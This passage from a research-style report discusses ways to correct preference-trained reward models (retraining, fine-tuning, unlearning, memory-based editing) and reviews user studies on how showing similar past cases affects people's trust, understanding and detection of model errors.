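**Relabeling or removing bad comparisons and then retraining** is the only repair that gives exactly the model that the corrected data would have produced, if the developer also keeps the randomness in training the same. Min and colleagues reversed the labels that their scores marked as harmful and retrained. Accuracy rose on the trusted comparisons, but some improvement was to be expected because they had used those same comparisons to pick out the labels. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias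 (2025) used a separate test set. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 8,500 choices between short summaries, then removed the 10% with the most harmful influence and retrained. Accuracy on 1,000 test comparisons rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

Removing comparisons can also make a reward model worse. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias deliberately removed the 30% of comparisons that a simpler gradient method rated most helpful, the retrained model did no better than chance. They had discarded the original posts to save computing time, so the model judged summaries without seeing the posts they summarised, and the result might differ with a full dataset.

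Instead of retraining from scratch, the developer can **fine-tune on the corrections** alone. This takes much less compute, but nothing keeps the model's other predictions from changing. In the one-parameter model, suppose there is a single correction in favour of short and the step size is 0.5. The weight goes from 0.693 to 0.360, then 0.065, then −0.193. After three steps on one comparison, the model predicts the short answer for every pair, although the rater's record still contains more choices of long. Mixing older comparisons into each step counteracts this, but brings the compute required closer to that of retraining.

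Unlearning tries to remove an example's effect without retraining, so that the model matches one retrained without that example. One approach subtracts the example's estimated influence, which gives a weight of 0.443, whereas retraining gives 0.405. Another trains in reverse, raising the loss on the unwanted comparison. With the same step size, the weight drops to 0.526 after one step, which removes too little, and to 0.341 after two, which removes too much. A developer who doesn't know the retrained value can't tell where to stop. Ilyas and Engstrom hope that their exact influences will allow near-perfect unlearning. Until someone shows this for reward models, a rater who wants a private choice completely removed should ask for retraining.

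One way to correct a reward model is to edit its parameters directly. In a model like Barreto and colleagues', which has 32 weights for each rater, a developer can lower the weight on a feature that tracks length. The change is immediate and easy to reverse, and it affects every pair in which that feature differs. A large network has no single weight for length, so an editing method has to calculate a small change to many parameters that produces the desired output. Such methods have mostly been used to correct facts in language models. It is fairly clear where a corrected fact should apply, since a new head of government should appear in every answer about who governs the country. The scope of a preference is less clear, because a rater who preferred one short answer hasn't said whether the preference covers all recipes, all factual questions or everything.

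*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which leaves the original model unchanged and stores corrections in a separate memory. For each new input, a classifier predicts whether any stored correction applies. If one does, a second, smaller model produces the output from the correction and the input. Otherwise the original model produces the output.

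They developed this arrangement for language tasks such as answering questions, but a reward model could use it too. A correction about eggs would then have no effect on any pair that the classifier marks as unrelated, and deleting the record would undo it. The weak point is the classifier. If it applies the egg correction to the tyre question, the rater gets the same error as when the system retrieves the wrong case. The second model must also follow the label in the correction it receives, and the small reward models that Wang and colleagues tested often did not.

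### How these repairs compare with editing cases

| Question | Vote over stored cases | Learned reward model | Fixed model with stored corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the rater find the responsible data? | Yes for the vote, but not for what shaped the encoder | Only as an estimate, or at several times the cost of training for each verdict | Yes if a correction decided the verdict; otherwise as for the learned model |
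| What does a change cost? | Editing one record | Retraining, or a cheaper update that only approximates it | Adding one record, once someone has trained the classifier and the second model |
| How far does a change spread? | To pairs that retrieve the case | To every pair that depends on the same parameters | To pairs that the classifier matches to the correction |
| Can the rater check the effect? | Exactly, for past pairs | By testing on comparisons outside the training data | By rerunning past pairs |

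Compared with a large model that thousands of people trained, a vote makes it easier to find the data behind an error and to check the effect of a correction, and it takes less computing. The gap is much smaller if the learned model is small. Suppose one rater has 200 comparisons and the model learns only 32 weights on fixed features. Its loss has the simple shape that influence functions assume, and Basu and colleagues note that the estimates are generally accurate in that setting. The developer may not even need them, because a program could quickly refit the 32 weights 200 times, leaving out a different comparison each time, and show the rater the exact effect of every deletion. The rater still could not correct the features, just as a rater cannot correct the encoder in a vote.

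How far a change should spread depends on what the rater meant. If the rater has come to prefer short answers in general, a case base is slow to learn it. When five retrieved cases vote on each prediction, it takes about three new choices of short answers to outvote old choices of long ones, and the rater has to make them separately for recipes, tax questions and every other subject whose cases don't retrieve one another. Ten such subjects would need about 30 corrections. In the one-parameter model, three new choices bring the total to five for short against four for long, which changes every prediction at once.

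There is evidence that preferences carry over between subjects. When Calderon and colleagues predicted human choices in a subject left out of training, accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 65.5% when the training data included it. For the two reward models, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A model that learns general weights can therefore help predict choices in a subject where the rater has never made one, while a vote would have to rely on distant cases.

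This advantage depends on the model learning the general rule. A rater who wants shorter answers contradicts what Verhoeven and colleagues' models had learned from everyone else, and those models tended to memorise such choices one by one. To check whether a model has learned the rule, a developer can hold out some of the rater's new choices, preferably on other subjects, train on the rest and test the model on the held-out choices. If accuracy improves on them, the correction has spread as the rater intended. If it improves only on the training comparisons, the model has in effect stored individual cases, as a case base does, but in a form nobody can inspect.

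## What people learn from being shown similar cases

Researchers have tested what people gain from reading cases, and their studies measure at least four outcomes. Suppose a rater sees the five cases of the running example beside the model's prediction that the long answer will be preferred. The rater may find the prediction convincing, learn to predict the model's choice on the next pair, notice that the current prediction is wrong, or make a correction that improves later predictions.

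A convincing explanation doesn't always help raters correct the model. A rater who really wanted the short answer might decide not to object after seeing three earlier choices of long answers, and the model would then miss a correction. A study that measures only how convincing an explanation is would count this as a success.

Few studies existed until recently. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, looked at 16 projects on explaining case-based systems and found that five had tested their explanations on people. One of the five had 11 participants and another had two.

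### How convincing people find a case

In 2003, Padraig Cunningham, Dónal Doyle and John Loughrey ran what Gates and Leake believe was the first of these studies. Their system predicted whether drinkers were over the legal alcohol limit, using details such as how long they had spent in the pub and how much they had drunk. The 37 participants saw predictions with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation, and rated how convincing they were. They found cases significantly more convincing than rules.

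Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, used the same task to test whether it matters how a system retrieves and presents its cases. They analysed the answers of 89 people, about 90% of whom had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each person saw predictions for 12 drinkers and, for each prediction, rated on a five-point scale how well the explanation helped them assess the system's decision, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system in future.

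The method of retrieval made no significant difference to the ratings. Some participants entered all the details at once, while others answered questions one at a time as the system narrowed its search. The researchers had expected the questions to make the process clearer and so raise the ratings.

Presentation did matter. One display showed only the most similar case, and two others added a summary of its similarities and differences, one as a table and one as text. People least liked the fourth display, which showed the most similar case on each side of the legal limit, so one of the two cases contradicted the prediction. The table gives how many points higher each of the other displays scored, where the difference was significant.

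| Display | Good information | Convincing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar case only | not significant | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| With a table of similarities | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| With a text about similarities | 0.37 | not significant | 0.25 |

When the researchers adjusted for whether the prediction was correct and how similar the case was, all nine differences became significant. The differences are small, and no display was rated poorly, but they create a problem for a model that decides by vote. A developer who picked the best-rated display would leave out the running example's two choices of the short answer, which are the rater's best clue that the prediction is doubtful.

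In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) report a preliminary evaluation with 12 people in which caveats appeared to damage users' confidence in the system. But lower confidence is the right response to a prediction that received 57% of the vote.

Contradicting cases may be more useful to people who already suspect a mistake. Gates and colleagues describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues that included decisions about whether to admit patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, to hospital. Showing participants the nearest case with the opposite outcome had little effect overall, but it helped when they thought the recommendation was wrong.

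About half of the 12 predictions in *Cases are King* were wrong, and participants were not told which. Whether a prediction was correct affected all three ratings. The researchers suspect that wrong predictions got lower ratings, but leave this for further study. If they are right, people can sense a bad prediction in a familiar task. People know that drinking more and skipping dinner raise the blood alcohol level, so participants could judge for themselves whether a past case was relevant. That is much harder when each case is a pair of long texts.

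### Whether cases seem fair

Poché and colleagues conclude from user studies that similar examples generally convince people more than other explanations do. Two of the best-known exceptions concern fairness. Binns and colleagues (2018) asked people how just they found automated decisions such as loan approvals, and Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked how fair they found predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. In both studies, people gave lower ratings when the explanations were based on cases than when they were of other kinds.

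Su and colleagues reply that none of the case-based systems in such studies gave faithful explanations. A faithful explanation would address one possible complaint, which is that the case shown had nothing to do with the decision. A loan applicant could not fairly make that complaint if the system had actually used the other customer's case to decide.

But an applicant may object to being judged by what other people did, and a faithful explanation only confirms that this happened. Participants also couldn't have told from the wording whether an explanation was faithful, so a faithful system that gave the same explanation could have met the same reaction. The reply is a good reason not to assume that these results hold for faithful systems, but it doesn't show that people would find such systems fairer. An experiment could test that by truthfully telling participants which of the cases they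 see decided the outcome.

The objection to being judged by strangers mostly disappears when the case base contains only the rater's own choices, though a weaker form of it remains if other people's comparisons trained the encoder. The rater may also object to being bound by precedent at all, feeling that a choice made last year shouldn't settle what they want today.

### Understanding the model and following its advice

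van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, measured understanding, persuasion and performance separately. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes. A system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual, depending on factors such as planned exercise, alcohol and the temperature. Some participants saw the rule behind the advice. Others saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the alternative had. A third group saw no explanation. There were two experiments, each with 45 people.

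The first experiment tested understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that had decided it. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved the predictions. Rules helped people name the deciding factor, but examples did not. People's ratings of their own understanding were practically uncorrelated with how well they predicted the advice (*r* = −0.007). The researchers suspect that the advice was too intuitive for explanations to teach people much.

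In the second experiment, the system was wrong a third of the time. Participants found out during practice whether each of their decisions was correct, so they could learn where the system failed. They then faced 30 test situations without this feedback. People who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation (*p* < 0.001), and so did people who saw rules (*p* = 0.049). Neither group made significantly more correct decisions.

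The explanations therefore led people to accept the predictions more often without making them measurably more accurate. With so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. It is still the clearest evidence against judging an explanation by how often people accept the prediction, because people also accepted wrong predictions more often.

### Noticing mistakes

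*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies of how seeing similar cases affects people's view of a classifier's errors. A neural network classified handwritten digits, and a separate case-based system picked out similar training images to explain each result. Participants judged the classifications with or without these images, at error rates from 3% to 60%.

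The images changed people's view only of wrong classifications, which they judged "less incorrect" but still recognised as errors. The images didn't increase trust in the network, and trust fell as errors became more common, starting from an error rate of 3%. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes two experiments with 349 participants, probably from the same series, in which people again judged errors less incorrect when shown the images, and lost trust when the error rate was above 4%.

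Someone who sees a sloppy 7 that the network took for a 1, next to three 1s that look much like it, is right to conclude that the mistake was understandable, and one could count that as a success. But the mistake needs correcting as much as any other. A rater who sees why the model predicted the long answer may let the prediction pass as a reasonable guess, and the case base will keep producing it.

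All the participants in those studies could read the digits. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested what happens when people can't. They showed 96 English speakers the network's classifications of familiar digits and of digits from Kannada, an Indian language, each with three similar training images. Participants first saw a reference image of every digit. Of the 42 classifications, 18 were wrong. The percentages in the table leave out neutral answers.

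| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications that people recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the images for wrong classifications, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed more than half of the errors in Kannada, the unfamiliar script, yet they rated the similar images at least as helpful for Kannada as for the familiar script. They had no experience of how much a Kannada digit can vary before it becomes a different digit, and three similar images were not enough for them to learn this. Because everyone in the experiment saw the images, the results can't show whether people would have caught more or fewer errors without them.

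Raters are experts on their own taste, so they should be closer to the first column than the second. This holds for length or tone, where they only have to know what they like. It is less certain when they compare two answers about tax law, because they may prefer the one that reads better without noticing that it is wrong. Seeing three earlier choices of well-written answers won't reveal the error.

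### When people and encoders see different similarities

A similar case helps only if the reader can see the similarity. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* makes this point about systems that retrieve cases using specialist knowledge, since a user without that knowledge may not see why a case is relevant. An encoder causes the same difficulty for everyone, because it may rely on features that no person would think of.

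Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, measured how much this matters. They started with image classifiers that could tell butterflies from moths, or healthy lungs from pneumonia on a chest X-ray, with over 97% accuracy. They then showed crowdworkers a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. This produced 4,000 judgments for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays.

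Write *a* for the image that the worker judged closer to *r*, *b* for the other, and *d* for the distance between two images in the encoder. Liu and colleagues trained a new encoder to minimise

$$\lambda L_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda)\sum \max\big(d(r,a) - d(r,b) + 1,\; 0\big)$$

where the first term is the usual penalty for classification errors and λ, set to 0.5, balances the two aims. A human judgment stops adding to the loss once *a* is closer to *r* than *b* is by at least 1. For example, distances of 2.0 and 2.5 put the images in the right order but still add 0.5 to the sum, because the margin is too narrow.

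In the main test, participants classified images. For each one, they saw the most similar training image from each of the two classes, but not the model's prediction. For comparison, another group saw a random image from each class. The table gives the percentage of images that people classified correctly.

| Source of the two images | Butterfly or moth | Healthy or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on class labels only | 60.5 | 63.8 |
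| Random choice | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Encoder trained on labels and human similarity | 95.3 | 79.1 |

The label-trained encoder was part of a classifier that was almost always right, but for the insects, the images it selected as "similar" helped people significantly less than random ones. A model can therefore be highly accurate and still select unhelpful cases to show people.

The improvement probably came from the image of the wrong class. When people compared the two encoders' choices from the correct class, they preferred the new encoder's image only 53% of the time for insects, and for X-rays there was no significant difference. In simulations, the new encoder's advantage was usually larger for images from the wrong class. Training on labels separates the classes but does little to preserve information about which moth looks most like a given butterfly. In a preference model, this would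 affect the cases that contradict the prediction, which a rater needs in order to see where their taste changes.

Liu and colleagues also tried showing the nearest image from the class the model predicted and the *farthest* image from the other class. With the new encoder, people's accuracy rose to 97.8% for insects and 90.0% for X-rays. This display makes the other class look implausible, which steers people towards the model's answer even when it is wrong. It raised accuracy because the model was nearly always right. Liu and colleagues used it to compare encoders and don't recommend it for real decisions.

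They also reject using one encoder to predict and another that matches human judgment to pick the explanatory cases, because the result would be "persuasion rather than justification". To avoid this, a voting model would have to use the human-compatible encoder for the vote itself.

The participants in these experiments did not compare texts. A developer could adapt the method by showing a rater a new pair of answers alongside two earlier comparisons and asking which comparison the new pair resembles more. One rater is unlikely to answer thousands of such questions, and pooling many people's answers would bring back an encoder that reflects the group. However, people may agree more about which comparisons are alike than about which answer is better, a guess that would be worth testing.

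### When the reader made the choices

None of these studies showed participants their own past choices. A rater who reviews their own choices may remember making them, and can identify a misclick in a case that would look normal to a stranger. The rater also decides what counts as an error, because the model is supposed to predict that rater's choices.

People don't always repeat their own judgments, which weakens that authority. In a 2009 study, Xavier Amatriain and colleagues had people rate the same films several times and found that ratings at the ends of the scale were more stable than those in the middle. By analogy, a rater's choices should be least stable when the two answers are almost equally good.

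A simple calculation shows what instability does to corrections. Suppose that a rater has a settled preference about every pair and records it correctly with probability *q*, independently each time. Two choices on the same pair then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

With *q* = 0.9, the rater gives the same answer on 82% of repeated pairs and a different one on 18%, although only 10% of the stored labels are slips. When two choices disagree, the newer one is just as likely to be the slip, so relabelling the old case to match it would be no better than tossing a coin, unless the rater remembers the slip or has some other reason to prefer one choice. A third choice, made without seeing the others, would give the right label 90% of the time.

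A rater who sees the old choice may defend it simply because it appears under their name, which makes that independence hard to achieve. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph as if they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. If this carries over to answers from a language model, a rater may find good reasons for a mislabelled choice and leave it in place. Raters could misremember a comparison of long texts from months ago even more easily than a face they chose a few seconds earlier.

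Seeing past choices and a prediction may also influence the rater's new judgment. Dan Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to rate films again while it displayed a predicted rating, sometimes deliberately set too high or too low. Users' ratings moved towards the displayed number whether or not it was accurate. Showing a rater five old choices and a prediction could have a similar effect, and Kenny and colleagues' finding that people judge errors less harshly when shown cases is consistent with this. Neither study used the participants' own past choices, so the size of the effect on a rater is unknown. It could be larger, because people like to be consistent, or smaller, because they know their own taste.

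If anchoring does sway raters, errors will accumulate in the case base. When a rater accepts a wrong prediction that they prefer the long answer, the case base gains another example of the long answer being chosen. That example counts toward the prediction for the next similar pair and appears in its explanation, where it may influence the rater again. The model's measured accuracy would rise because the rater and the model would agree more often, even if the rater's original taste hadn't changed.

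An interface can reduce this risk by having raters choose before they see the prediction or any cases. If a rater changes their mind after seeing the cases, the system should store both choices in order. This takes more effort than approving a prediction, so a developer might do it only for a random sample of pairs. Agreement between the predictions and the raters' first choices on that sample would estimate accuracy without any influence from the display.

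None of these experiments let participants edit a stored case and then measured whether the model improved, so they don't test the fourth outcome. Recent work on preference memories is closely related but doesn't test it either. For example, the wearer of Wang and Zhang's EgoVeil can correct its memory, but nobody in their tests reacted to displayed cases.

A direct test could start with each rater making a few hundred choices, some of them repeats. The researchers would then reverse a small number of the stored labels. One group of raters would correct the model's wrong predictions while seeing the retrieved cases, and another would only say which answer they preferred. The researchers could count how many reversed labels each group found and how many correct labels it changed. A week later, the same raters would choose between new pairs of answers without seeing cases or predictions. The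 better set of corrections would be the one whose model predicted more of those choices.
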